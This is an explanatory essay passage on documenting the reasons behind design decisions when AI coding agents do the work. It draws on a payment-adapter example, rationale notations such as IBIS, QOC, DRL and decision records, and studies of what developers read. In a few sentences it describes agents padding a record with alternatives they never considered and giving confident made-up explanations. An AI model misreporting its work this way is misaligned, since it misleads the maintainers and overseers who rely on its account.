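The scores without contact are low partly because the tests require details that nobody could guess, such as the exact form of the program's inputs and outputs. Still, the models failed many tasks even when they could ask as many questions as they liked. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested this way and scored 67%. Asking also doesn't rule out a wrong assumption. When Li and colleagues questioned the agent about requirements that the client had fully explained, it still answered wrongly on 2.8–6.4% of them, depending on the model.

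An agent's silent guesses are often right, which is one reason for it not to ask about everything. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that in 41.1% of cases, models met a requirement more than 98% of the time even though the prompt didn't mention it. But when a newer version of a model replaced an older one, performance got worse almost twice as often on unstated requirements as on stated ones. A user who has seen an agent guess correctly many times may have no warning when it starts guessing wrong.

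When an agent states an assumption, the user can correct it, but the assumption may still be wrong and the agent's work isn't necessarily better. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from users' questions to three agents that search the literature and write reports. For example, when a question about a drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation no longer mentioned the operation, one agent's answer shifted toward bleeding in the lungs. In 48–93% of runs with the vaguest questions, depending on the agent and the set of questions, the agents showed no sign of noticing a gap. In three of the four conditions, the reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that didn't. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the more serious gaps, which were harder to fill with a guess.

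If nobody corrects a wrong assumption, later work can come to depend on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. They built later work on mistakes they hadn't noticed, and agents that reviewed the work could barely tell whether it was correct. A single outside message saying that something was wrong recovered part of the loss, but a fresh start without that message did not. In the payment example, an agent that later adds refunds would find an adapter that passes amounts on unchanged, and might take this as evidence that billing stores cents.

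## How has software engineering tried to record the reasons that actions do not show?

People usually explain an action by citing a goal and a belief. A man carries an umbrella because he wants to stay dry and expects rain. Or he might carry it because he wants shade and expects sun, and a neighbor who sees him leave the house can't tell which. Many pairs of goal and belief lead to the same action.

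The same is true of the adapter in the payment library example. An agent might have written it to keep the diff small or to avoid breaking programs outside the project that import billing's payment function.

Rejected options are even harder to see, because an agent can compare two designs without calling a tool. It could have considered making the services call version 4 directly and dismissed the idea between entries 03 and 04. Programmers who try to recover a design from finished code have the same difficulty. Ornburn and Rugaber, in *Recognition and Representation of Design Decisions*, describe a design decision as a choice among alternatives and catalog common choices that a reader can recognize in code. If a program stores the result of a calculation in a variable, for example, the alternative was to repeat the calculation each time. A reader can often name an alternative, but the code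 doesn't show whether the programmer thought of it. Ornburn and Rugaber partly blame the design notations of the time, which could describe the combined result of many decisions but not the individual decisions.

The University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material* explains that a written rationale helps when someone later finds what looks like a better solution. They can see whether the designers considered that solution and discarded it for some reason, or never considered it.

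### What behavior alone can reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone does not determine what an agent wants. They were interested in AI systems that learn people's preferences by watching them, but the result applies to any agent. It uses three terms:

- A policy, π, is a complete rule for what the agent does in every situation.
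- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. It represents what the agent wants.
- A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It represents how the agent pursues what it wants, including its skill, biases and mistakes.

An explanation of the agent's behavior is a pair (p, R), where p is a planner that turns the reward function R into the agent's policy π, so that p(R) = π. The theorem is that such a planner exists for any π and any R. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is, so that any R fits the behavior.

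Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out that planner, even though it looks like a cheat. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy. That planner, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, contains hardly anything else, so the pair is among the simplest explanations available.

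Simplicity also can't separate an explanation from one that reverses both the planner and the reward function. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function R as p would treat −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) fits the behavior exactly as well as (p, R) and is about as simple. For example, an agent that wants customers to pay what they owe, and is good at its job, behaves exactly like an agent that wants them to pay the wrong amount and fails every time.

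Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments but no proof, that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complex than the cheating ones. The measure of simplicity also depends on the choice of programming language.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows nothing about the planner but already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more observation cannot help. To get any further, the observer needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what the agent probably wants or how well it reasons. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about one another's motives and mistakes.

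A log covers one session, so its reader knows far less about the agent's behavior than the observer in the theorem, who knows what the agent does in every possible situation. The log alone therefore can't establish what the agent wanted. But the reader usually has the request too, and can assume that the agent made a reasonably competent attempt to carry it out. This assumption rules out the agent that tries to overcharge customers and fails, but it doesn't distinguish the agent that wanted a small diff from the one that wanted to protect outside programs, because both made a competent attempt. The reader's guess may still be a good one, since the theorem doesn't imply that all explanations are equally likely.

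Armstrong and Mindermann also caution that a person who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail, and the same caution applies to the agent and the reports service.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the theorem's authors, distinguishes theories that will always make the same predictions from theories that agree on the data so far but may differ in the future. An explanation and its mirror image are of the first kind, so no observation will ever separate them. The everyday reasons for the adapter are of the second kind. Suppose a user requested the same change in a project that no outside program uses. An agent that had written the adapter only to protect outside programs would have no need for one there. That test requires new runs, and it would show what the agent tends to do, but the agent may still have had some other reason in the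 original session.

### Three reasons for the same adapter

Anyone who changes the code later needs to know the reason for the adapter, because the reason determines which changes are safe.

| Possible reason for the adapter | Change that this reason forbids |
|---|---|
| Programs outside the project import `charge` from billing, and the user wanted the public interface unchanged | Renaming `charge` or changing its arguments |
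| The company may switch to another payment provider, so only one file should depend on the library | Letting a new service import paylib4 directly |
| If version 4 fails with real customers, someone must be able to return to version 3 by editing one file | Making billing or orders rely on features that only version 4 has |

All three reasons fit the ten log entries and the diff. A programmer who knows why people usually put a library behind an adapter might guess the one about switching providers, and could easily be wrong. If the agent only wanted to make fewer edits, its reason rules out none of these changes, and the next developer can delete the adapter.

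Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) describes how a newcomer who finds such a decision without its rationale can either accept it blindly or change it blindly. Either may turn out fine, but a team that accepts too many decisions it doesn't understand becomes afraid to change anything. Reversing a decision blindly may break a requirement that nobody has tested yet. Here, a developer might rename `charge`, update the tests for billing and orders, and see all 36 pass, but the programs outside the project would stop working.

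### IBIS and the questions that nobody debates

Engineers call a written account of such reasons a design rationale. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues define it in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* as statements of the reasoning that explains, derives and justifies design decisions. They credit Horst Rittel as the first to argue for documenting it systematically. In 1970, Kunz and Rittel proposed a method called Issue-Based Information Systems (IBIS), which people can use with or without a computer.

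In IBIS, designers write down each question under debate as an *issue*, each proposed answer as a *position*, and each point for or against an answer as an *argument*. They resolve an issue by deciding which positions to accept. Labeled links show how issues relate, for instance that one is more general than another or replaces it. Rittel thought that design problems have no objective criteria for settling disagreements, so designers have to use judgment. An IBIS record therefore includes the rejected answers and the arguments for them.

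Between 1970 and 1980, projects tried IBIS at the United Nations, the West German parliament and other public bodies. None got past the pilot stage. Raymond McCall identified two gaps in the method. Designers had no way to record that the answer to one issue depends on the answer to another, and they left out questions that nobody debated. McCall's alternative, PHI (Procedural Hierarchy of Issues), treats every design question as an issue, whether or not anyone debates it. It also records that issue A "serves" issue B if the answer to A influences the answer to B.

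For the adapter, the main issue would be "How should billing and orders call version 4?", and the positions would be "through a shared adapter" and "directly". An IBIS record would probably not include the question "In what unit do the services store amounts?", because nobody debated it. In PHI, that question would serve the main issue, because the answer determines whether the adapter has to convert dollars to cents. But an agent that never considered units would leave the question out of either record.

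### The adapter decision in QOC

*Questions, Options, Criteria*, by MacLean, Young and colleagues, describes a notation called QOC, meant to help designers reason about a design and the consequences of changing it, and to help the original designers and later maintainers communicate. A *question* is a design problem, the *options* are its possible answers, and the *criteria* are the properties a good answer should have. The designer marks whether each option does well or badly on each criterion.

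Designers normally draw this as a diagram, but a table can hold the same content. Suppose the agent wrote the adapter to protect outside programs, and had considered two other designs. Its record might look like this:

Question: How should billing and orders call version 4 of the payment library?

| Criterion | Option 1: one shared adapter (chosen) | Option 2: direct calls to version 4 | Option 3: a separate adapter in each service |
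|---|---|---|---|
| Outside programs can still import `charge` from billing | + | − | + |
| Only one file depends on the library | + | − | − |
| There is no extra layer of code to maintain | − | + | − |
| Teams can change each service independently | − | + | + |

Each option has two plus signs, so counting them doesn't settle the choice. The agent had to rule out direct calls because the user had asked it to keep the public interface unchanged. It then chose the shared adapter because it preferred to have only one file depend on the library, even though teams could no longer change the services independently. The table needs a sentence giving these reasons, or a reader will know how the options compare but not why the agent chose as it did.

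The diff contains only the shared adapter. A developer who proposes separate adapters a year later can see from the QOC record that the agent considered them and why it rejected them. If the company has since assigned billing and orders to different teams, independence may now matter more, and the developer has good reason to reopen the question.

### Claims about claims in DRL

A plus sign in QOC is a judgment that someone may disagree with. *Decision Representation Language (DRL) and Its Support Environment* (Lee, 1989) presents a language that makes such judgments part of the argument. The three basic kinds of object in DRL are alternatives, goals and claims. Every link between an alternative and a goal is also a claim, so people can support, deny or qualify it like any other.

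Lee's example is the choice of a programming language for a project called Xanadu. One alternative is Lisp, and one goal is to minimize development time. The claim that using Lisp helps to minimize development time links the two, and a second claim, that Lisp provides high-level features, supports the first. A colleague could dispute that Lisp has these features, accept that it does but deny that they save time, or argue that development time should not be a goal. If someone gives an argument for Lisp that bears on none of the listed goals, Lee concludes that a goal is missing from the list.

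DRL treats facts as claims, because people often turn out to be wrong about things they regarded as facts. Each claim has a plausibility, which depends partly on the claims for and against it. Assumptions therefore fit naturally in the record. For example, the claim "the adapter charges customers correctly" would be qualified by the assumption "billing and orders store amounts in cents", and the first claim's plausibility would remain tentative until someone checked the assumption.

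Lee's design would also make some unexamined assumptions easier to notice. When someone adds an alternative, the system links it to every existing goal and marks each link as unevaluated. If "customers pay the correct amount" were one of the goals, the adapter would have an unevaluated link to it, and a reviewer could ask the agent about it. A log has no unevaluated links to review. However, the system creates these links only for goals that somebody has entered.

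In *What's in Design Rationale?*, Lee and Lai judged DRL to be the most expressive notation then available. Lee designed DRL, so the judgment is not independent, and a more expressive notation can take more work to use. Lee makes a similar point about a model by Jon Doyle, which people would find too demanding because it makes every step of reasoning explicit. Even in DRL, a record of the decision to write a four-line adapter could easily be longer than the adapter.

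### The same decision as an architecture decision record

Architecture decision records are much simpler. According to *Architecture Decision Record*, Michael Nygard coined the term in 2011, although others had kept logs of decisions before. In his article for Cognitect, Nygard writes that nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date. He proposes a text file of one or two pages for each significant decision, which the team stores in the same repository as the code. Some tools from 2026 adapt such records for coding agents.

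A record has five parts. The title is a short noun phrase. The context describes, in neutral language, the facts and pressures that bear on the decision. The decision itself is a statement of what the team will do. The status is "proposed" until the people involved agree, and then "accepted". The consequences include the bad ones as well as the good. For the adapter, the agent could have written:

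```
ADR 12: Shared adapter for version 4 of the payment library

Context
Version 4 renames the payment function and expects amounts in whole
cents. Programs outside this project import "charge" from billing. The
user asked us to keep the public interface unchanged. We have not
checked whether billing and orders store amounts in cents.

Decision
We will call version 4 through one adapter, shared/pay_adapter.py. It
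keeps the name and arguments of the old function and passes amounts on
unchanged.

Status
Proposed

Consequences
Outside programs will keep working without changes. Nobody should rename
"charge" or change its arguments while those programs depend on it.
Billing and orders now share a file, so a mistake in it affects both. If
either service stores dollars, its customers will pay one hundredth of
what they owe.
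```

A developer who wants to rename `charge` would find the answer directly in this record, but would have to infer it from the first criterion in the QOC table. However, none of the five parts is reserved for rejected options. An author can mention them in the context, but this record follows the format and doesn't mention direct calls or separate adapters.

The user also benefits from the sentence about cents, and can settle the question before accepting the record.

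### Should the record describe what really happened?

A designer can record the reasons for a decision as a history, with every false start in order, or as a justification of the result. In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), Parnas and Clements prefer a justification and openly say that it involves pretending.

Parnas and Clements list seven reasons why no software project follows the rational ideal of deriving each step of the design from complete requirements. For example, customers don't know exactly what they want, and many details emerge only during implementation, when some of them force the designers to backtrack. Designers also want to try out favorite ideas, and they reuse software from other projects to save money. A truthful history of a design would therefore contain many reasons that have little to do with the requirements.

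Parnas and Clements advise designers to follow the ideal process as closely as they can and to produce the documents that it would have produced. If information is missing, the designers note the gap where the information belongs and continue, expecting that this part may change. If they find an error, they correct it in every document it affects. When maintainers later change the program, they rewrite the documents as if the change had been in the original design. Parnas and Clements call this "faking" the process, but the documents must still describe the program accurately.

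They defend the practice by comparing it with mathematics. A mathematician's first proof of a theorem is often roundabout. Mathematicians then simplify it, sometimes over years, and publish the simpler version because readers want to know whether the theorem is true, not how someone discovered it. People who read software documents likewise want to understand the program.

Parnas and Clements also object to histories on practical grounds. Much documentation presents facts in the order they occurred to the writer or the order in which the program runs, so readers struggle to find what they need or notice that something is missing. They recommend first deciding which questions a document must answer, then giving every fact exactly one place in it. An agent's closing message that retells its session step by step has the defect they describe, even if each sentence is true.

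Parnas and Clements make one exception by recording every alternative that the designers considered and rejected, along with why they considered it and why they finally rejected it. They acknowledge that the ideal documents would not contain this, but they include it because the designers themselves may wonder about a choice months or even hours later, and maintainers will have many of the same questions years afterward. A rejected design is worth recording because the next developer may well think of it too, whereas a misread file or a typing error is of little interest to designers or maintainers once someone has corrected it.

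As evidence that their approach is useful, Parnas and Clements report that a requirements document for the A-7 aircraft's software was still in use many years after the software went into service. Testers used it to choose their tests. This is a single case that Parnas himself worked on, and it doesn't show how much the rejected alternatives contributed.

Parnas and Clements's advice affects what it means for an agent's narrative to be true. Suppose the agent wrote the adapter because it meant fewer edits, then noticed that outside programs import `charge` from billing, and kept the adapter for that reason. A history would include both reasons. A document in the style of Parnas and Clements would include only the second, which tells a maintainer that `charge` must keep its name. That is true whatever the agent was thinking when it wrote the adapter. But someone using the document to study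 whether the agent considers the public interface before editing would wrongly conclude that it had done so here.

Asking why the adapter is right for this program is therefore different from asking what led the agent to write it, and a true answer to one question may be a false answer to the other. A user who reads "I used an adapter to keep the public interface unchanged" can't tell which question the sentence is meant to answer.

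The exception for rejected alternatives limits how much a writer can pretend. "I considered separate adapters and rejected them" is true only if the agent did consider them. If the agent thinks of the alternative afterward and adds it to make the record look thorough, the record is false, even if the arguments against the alternative are sound. Likewise, the writer may leave out how the agent found the unit, but should not write "the services store cents" if nobody checked.

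Cognitect's approach preserves more of the history. If the team later replaces the adapter with direct calls, it writes a new record and keeps ADR 12, marked as superseded. Parnas and Clements would rewrite the design document as if direct calls had been the plan from the start, so the adapter could appear only as a rejected alternative. Their document is easier for a developer who needs to know how the program works today, but the old record is more useful to someone investigating why customers paid too little last March.

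### Naur's case against documents

All these methods assume that designers can put their reasons into writing. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argues that the most important knowledge about a program exists only in its programmers' minds, and that documents are secondary. He calls this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has the theory of an activity can perform it well and also explain it, justify it, and answer questions about it.

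Naur names three areas in which this knowledge goes beyond any documentation:

- The programmer can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and why the program leaves out the rest of the world.
- The programmer can justify each part. The justification may cite design rules or comparisons with alternatives, but the programmer must judge which rules and comparisons are relevant, and that judgment rests in the end on intuition.
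- When someone requests a change, the programmer can see which of the program's existing abilities the new need resembles, and so where the change belongs. Naur holds that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than the resemblance between two faces or two tunes.

His main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler for one language, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The patches did not use facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. Group A saw the problem instantly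 and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

Naur concludes that a program "dies" when the team that has its theory dissolves, even if the program continues to run. He considers it strictly impossible to recover the theory from documents alone, and recommends that a new team usually discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch. He was writing about people, and it is unclear whether a language model can have a theory in Ryle's sense. But a new agent session that starts with only the code and some decision records is in a similar position to the programmers who took over from group B and had nobody from group A to ask.

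Parnas and Clements are much more optimistic about documents. They expect new programmers with an up-to-date, rational set of documents not to depend completely on the old staff. This works only if the team itself uses the documents throughout the project. People who write documentation only at the end of a project tend to leave out the major decisions, which by then seem obvious to them. They record small details instead, and newcomers can't follow the result. On this view, many failed handovers are due to bad documents.

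In the compiler case, group B was highly motivated and had documents that covered the facilities it needed, so better documents might not have helped. But this also means that someone had already written down much of what group B missed. The case shows that reading did not give group B the understanding that group A had. It does not show that nobody could have expressed that understanding. Naur's evidence is also limited to a few cases from his own experience or from people who told him about theirs.

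Fischer and colleagues think a partial account of the reasoning behind a design can be valuable. They consider a complete account impossible, because designers make some decisions while building and are not conscious of their reasons. They also consider it undesirable, since many decisions are trivial and recording them all would take too much time away from the design work.

Fischer and colleagues saw this limit in courses where students designed a shopping center and recorded their reasons in PHI. The students managed well until they began to draw the buildings in detail, when it became practically impossible to get them to keep recording their reasons. Two other students, who didn't know what the researchers expected, documented the work of a different class and reported that the designers became "unable or unwilling" to talk once they started drawing. This supports Naur if the designers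 were unable to talk, but if they were unwilling, the problem was the effort or the interruption. The researchers responded by building software that connects the written arguments to the drawing tools.

Naur's argument is strongest for questions that nobody has foreseen. Group A could explain what was wrong with each patch once group B had proposed it, but its members could not have written down in advance an answer to every possible proposal. A decision record has the same limit. The record for the adapter contains an answer for a developer who wants to rename `charge`, because its author expected that question. If the company starts selling in Japan, where prices are in whole yen, a developer will have to decide whether the adapter or the services should handle currencies, and neither the decision record nor the QOC table contains the answer.

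## Do the people who take over the work need the reasons?

Writing down reasons and reading them takes time, so a decision record is worth having only if somebody later wants what it contains. Researchers have studied this by collecting the questions developers ask at work, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Herbsleb and Kuwana (1993), in *Preserving Knowledge in Design Projects*, analyzed the questions that designers asked in real design meetings. Most were about what the software was supposed to do, and few were about the reasons for a decision. A team relying on this finding alone would focus on clear requirements and put much less effort into recording reasons.

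Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007), in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, watched 17 Microsoft developers during their normal work. They recorded what information each developer looked for, where, and whether the search succeeded, and sorted the searches into 21 types. Fifteen developers wanted to know what their coworkers had been doing, while only six wanted to know why somebody had implemented code in a certain way. But "Why was the code implemented this way?" was the question developers postponed or gave up on second most often, after the question of which code had caused the program's current state.

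Both studies suggest that developers ask for reasons fairly rarely. But a count of questions can understate the problem, because a question that a colleague answers in ten seconds counts as much as one that holds up work for a day. Ko and colleagues observed developers at work, and all but two of them put off decisions because they lacked some knowledge about the design. For example, to judge whether a variable's value was wrong, they had to know whether the designer had deliberately ignored that value or overlooked it. Reviewers of the Ariane code faced the same question about the three unprotected variables. The type of work probably matters too, since many of the teams were fixing bugs in existing code rather than planning new software.

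In *Maintaining Mental Models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) asked Microsoft developers which of 19 possible problems were serious for them. In the 104 replies they analyzed, understanding the rationale behind code ranked first. The table shows some of the answers.

| Problem | Developers who called it serious |
|---|---|
| Finding out the reasons behind existing code | 66% |
| Frequent interruptions by colleagues or a manager who need something else done | 62% |
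| Making sense of other people's code | 56% |
| Learning how the code came to be as it is | 51% |
| Making sense of their own old code | 17% |

The figures include people who only "somewhat" agreed, and the researchers chose the list of problems. Still, more detailed questions got similar answers. Of the respondents, 82% agreed that it takes a lot of effort to understand why code is implemented the way it is, and 73% said the same about finding out whether code was meant as a temporary workaround. In the payment library example, a developer who wants to delete the adapter would need to know whether it was meant to be temporary.

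### Does it matter whether the author is still there?

The results would be consistent if reasons mattered most when the people who made the decisions are absent. Designers in a meeting are making the decisions themselves, so they already know most of the reasons. A maintainer has to work with decisions that other people made, perhaps years ago.

The survey by LaToza and colleagues supports this. More than three times as many developers had serious trouble understanding other people's code as understanding their own old code. But developers also remember how their own code works, so knowing the reasons doesn't explain the whole difference. Newcomers to a team were much more likely than established members to read its design documents. Teams kept 61% of their documents about cross-team issues up to date, compared with 51% of those about internal issues. This may be because people on other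 teams can't easily ask the team, but LaToza and colleagues point out that these documents also define how the teams' code fits together.

Ko and colleagues observed that developers went to coworkers for information more than to any other source, because in most cases nobody had recorded the design knowledge. If the coworker was away, the developer sent an email and the task stopped until a reply came.

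Absent authors can't fully explain why these developers called rationale their most serious problem, because most of them worked near people who knew the answers. LaToza and colleagues found that almost every team had a "historian", often its lead developer, who had been with the code longest and answered questions about it. A colleague can usually answer, but the developer first has to work out whom to ask, interrupt that person, and explain the question. Being interrupted this way is the second most serious problem in the table.

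None of these studies compared how people work on the same code with and without its author, so the explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly. If it is right, reasons should matter more for agents' work than for most human work. In *The Intent Debt*, Osmani (2026) notes that an agent starts most sessions with nothing from earlier work except what somebody has put where it can read it. Once the session that produced the payment adapter ends, people can't question the agent that wrote it unless the user reopens the saved session, and they have no historian to ask instead.

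### What the records of ten bugs left out

In *The Secret Life of Bugs*, Aranda and Venolia (2009) compared electronic records of software bugs with the accounts of the people involved. They chose ten recently closed bugs from three product divisions at Microsoft, nine at random and one because a customer had reported it. For each bug, they started from its database entry and worked backward, contacting everyone who had handled it or was mentioned in the record, and following up each document, email and further name. They interviewed 26 people. They then surveyed other Microsoft employees about the last bug each had helped to resolve, and received 110 replies.

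They kept four versions of every bug's history, each based on more evidence than the one before. The table adds up the events in all ten histories.

| Evidence used | Events found |
|---|---|
| The bug record, analyzed automatically | 103 |
| Also emails and other electronic records, analyzed automatically | 315 |
| Also a person's reading of all this material | 519 |
| Also interviews with the participants | 617 |

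A careful human reader found five times as many events as a program that used only the bug record. Interviews added fewer events, and for four of the bugs they added none. The totals depend heavily on three complicated bugs, which account for 499 of the 617 events.

The histories also differed in content. The bug records were wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases and incomplete in all ten. Even with every electronic trace that Aranda and Venolia could find, the history lacked important details in nine cases. The survey showed that similar faults were common elsewhere in the company:

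| Part of the record | Example from the ten bugs | Survey replies |
|---|---|---|
| How the team resolved the bug | One record said "Won't Fix" when it should have said "By Design" | Inaccurate for 10% of bugs |
| Steps that reproduce the bug | Missing from one record | Incomplete, inaccurate or missing for 18% |
| Root cause | Missing from some records | Incomplete, inaccurate or missing for 26% |
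| What the team did to fix it | Missing from three records | Incomplete, inaccurate or missing for 35% |
| Link to the changed code | Missing from two records | Missing for 23% of the bugs that needed a code change |
| Owner | Some listed owners had no part in the work | The owner led the work on 34% of bugs and had nothing to do with 11% |

Some records also gave a false idea of when things happened. One team had resolved its bug before anybody created a record of it. Two other records stayed open long after the fix because the person responsible forgot to close them. Most in-person conversations left no trace, and in some cases one of those conversations was the key event in the bug's history.

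An accurate record could also mislead. One developer committed hundreds of new lines soon after a colleague found a bug, which looks extraordinarily fast. The interview showed that he had copied the lines from the code of his old company, which Microsoft had acquired, and connected them to the new program.

Aranda and Venolia judged that "why" questions were probably the hardest to answer without the participants. Examples include why a group sorting bugs decided not to fix one of them, why a tester reported a failure she suspected was a false alarm, and why the minute-by-minute updates and frantic emails in one record suddenly stopped for weeks. The answers came out in interviews and often explained the rest of the bug's history.

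An agent's harness would prevent many of these faults. People fill in bug records by hand, and they forget or choose the wrong option from a menu. A harness copies each call as it happens, so it doesn't lose the link between an action and a code change or put events in the wrong order. But it has no more access than the bug database did to reasons, or to a decision that the user and a colleague made in conversation before they wrote the request.

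The study provides limited evidence about whether successors need the reasons. It covers one company, only 7.3% of those invited answered the survey, and it relies on people's memories of their own work, which can be wrong. Aranda and Venolia think the problem may be smaller in open-source projects, where people communicate mostly in writing. They were studying how people coordinate, so their results show that reasons were missing from the records, but not that the next developer would have worked better with them.

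### Do written reasons help?

Surprisingly few experiments have tested this by giving people the reasons and measuring their work. Burge (2008), in *Design rationale*, surveyed more than 30 years of research and found that many projects, perhaps most, had little or no empirical evaluation. A later paper, *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture*, still describes very few studies that test whether more rationale leads to better quality.

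*Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (Sutcliffe and Ryan, 1997) summarizes one of the early tests, which Karsenty ran in 1996. Designers had to reuse an earlier solution to a mechanical engineering problem, and received documents that described the solution and the reasons for its design. The documents answered 41% of the designers' questions, such as why the original designers had made a decision and what other choices they had. The unanswered questions included how the device worked and what properties its interfaces had.

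Demand for reasons looks much stronger here than in the meetings that Herbsleb and Kuwana studied, which fits the idea that reasons matter more to people who did not make the decisions. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Karsenty's figure is the share of questions that the documents could answer, and people reading a document full of reasons may ask more about reasons. The 59% is just as important for anyone who writes such documents, because people who take over a design also need to know how it works, and they can't learn that from a list of decisions.

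Three later studies were controlled experiments on software. In *Is a Design Rationale Vital when Predicting Change Impact?*, Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell (2000) asked participants to work out which parts of a system a planned change would affect. Only some participants had a document giving the reasons for the system's design. On one of the two systems tested, those with the document were significantly faster and more often correct, but the results for the other were inconclusive.

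In *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Becker and Cantone, 2006), 50 master's students decided what to do when a project's requirements changed. Both individually and in teams, the students made better decisions when they had the documented reasons, but they did not decide any faster.

These results suggest that written reasons can help people change a design, but the conditions were favorable. Participants were given the relevant document and time to read it, whereas a developer at work has to suspect that it exists, find it, and decide whether it still matches the code. The studies also measured how well people worked with the reasons but did not account for the time spent writing them.

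In *The value of design rationale information*, Falessi, Briand and colleagues (2013) start from the view that complete rationale documentation is not worth the effort of writing, maintaining and reading it. They therefore tested which parts people need, in two experiments with 75 master's students. The value of an item depended on its type, such as an assumption or a related requirement, and on the reader's task. Keeping only the items that readers had needed at least half of the time cut the documentation to about half its full size.

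The writer has to predict the reader's task, which is difficult. A developer who wants to rename `charge` in the payment adapter needs to know about the outside programs that import it. Someone investigating wrong charges needs to know the assumption about cents, and may never care about the outside programs.

### Why teams stopped recording reasons

Few teams kept recording their reasons long enough to find out whether it helped. Sutcliffe and Ryan taught the QOC notation of questions, options and criteria to about twelve software designers at one company, then had the group use it for 15 minutes to plan a safety device for a gas jet. Almost a third of what the designers said was about the notation, for instance whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion, and a smaller share was about alternative designs.

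Eight months later, none of the seven designers who gave further feedback had used QOC again, and none expected to. One complaint was that it was "too time consuming for the benefits", and another was that even small areas of a design produced massive diagrams. This wasn't a fair trial of the notation, since the training took only about 20 minutes and no manager had encouraged the designers to continue. Five of the seven said they had lacked an opportunity to use it, because they mostly extended existing software. But most of them did use other design methods, so they were not against methods in general.

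The deeper problem is that the developer who writes a note gives up time now, while the person who benefits may be a stranger who joins the team in three years. LaToza and colleagues found that developers who had searched the code, failed, and interrupted a colleague to learn the reason for something almost never wrote the answer down, even when the writing would have taken a minute. The next person then had to repeat the search. Adding a comment to the code meant checking the file out, editing it, checking it back in, and perhaps going through a review and running the tests. Some developers also felt that their new knowledge wasn't authoritative enough for a permanent comment, or worried that a comment under their name would make them the expert on that code.

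Developers had good reasons to ignore the design documents that others did write. The documents were scattered across internal websites without a usable search, and a developer who found one couldn't be sure that it still described the code. In interviews, developers described the documents as almost "write-only media" because hardly anyone opened them again after they had helped the author think and given reviewers something to discuss. In a second survey, however, developers said that their teams kept about half of their internal design documents current. LaToza and colleagues could not explain the difference.

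A team that writes many documents may still leave out the reasons. A developer told Ko and colleagues about long design meetings that ended in agreement, but said that "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". Ko and colleagues suggest that teams might do better to record design knowledge when somebody asks for it than to try to record everything. Many developers liked talking in person, which also avoids the effort of writing notes that nobody will read.

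### What changes when an agent does the writing

Suppose a note takes *w* minutes to write. Later, *n* people read it and spend *r* minutes each. For each reader, there is a probability *p* that the note is useful, in which case it saves *s* minutes of searching or repair. The net benefit in minutes is then

n(ps − r) − w

A human author who never needs the note gains nothing from writing it and loses *w*, so the note often doesn't get written even when the whole formula is positive. An agent can write a decision record in seconds, which makes *w* almost zero in human time, and it doesn't avoid becoming the expert on somebody else's code.

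But a note is worth reading only if *ps* is greater than *r*. If a note takes two minutes to read and can save an hour, it must help more than one reader in 30. An agent writes so quickly that it can easily produce a note for every trivial choice, which lowers *p*. A developer who reads 30 notes to find the one that saves an hour has saved no time overall, and developers who expect this will stop reading the notes.

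The study of developers and agents by Kumar and colleagues suggests that people already choose which parts of an agent's output to read. In early 2025, 19 professional developers used the coding tool Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 33 open issues in projects to which they had contributed before. The agent typically added a written explanation after changing code. The developers reviewed the diff after 67% of the responses that changed code, but read the explanation after only 31%. They ranked detailed explanations of changes last among the tool's features. Developers who had used Cursor before the study read 18% of the explanations, compared with 35% for the others.

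People may still need the reasons in other situations. The developers watched the agent's steps live for 95% of the responses that changed code, and they knew the projects. Like them, designers in a meeting rarely ask why, because they are there when the decision is made. The developers also worked on tasks of less than an hour and didn't have to come back to the code a year later. When they gave the agent a whole issue at once and its fix was incomplete, they had to work out the reasoning behind its changes, which could take a long time.

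A developer who gives a current agent a day's work and leaves sees none of the steps. If absence increases the need for reasons, this developer should want them more than the people in the study did. But no comparable study has measured what such developers read, and the longer work also gives them a much bigger diff to check in the time they have.

Osmani argues that unrecorded reasons cause more problems when agents do the work. The essay uses Margaret-Anne Storey's model, which distinguishes technical debt (code that has become hard to change), cognitive debt (a team's loss of understanding of its own code) and intent debt (the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons). A human newcomer used to pick up the reasons over months from conversations and code reviews. An agent starts over in every session, so a missing reason causes problems each time, and with 20 agents at work those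 problems are multiplied by 20.

Osmani thinks agents can help with technical and cognitive debt but can only guess at reasons that nobody wrote down. If an interface waits 300 milliseconds before it responds, an agent can't tell from the code whether somebody tested that delay, chose it for the user's comfort, or typed a number and forgot about it. The agent may still offer a confident explanation. The essay presents no data, but its argument is sound when the reason exists only in a person's head. It applies less well to choices that an agent makes itself. The agent chose the payment adapter, so nobody on the team has to supply the reason, and the easiest time to ask the agent is during that session. Osmani likewise recommends writing short decision records at the moment of the decision.

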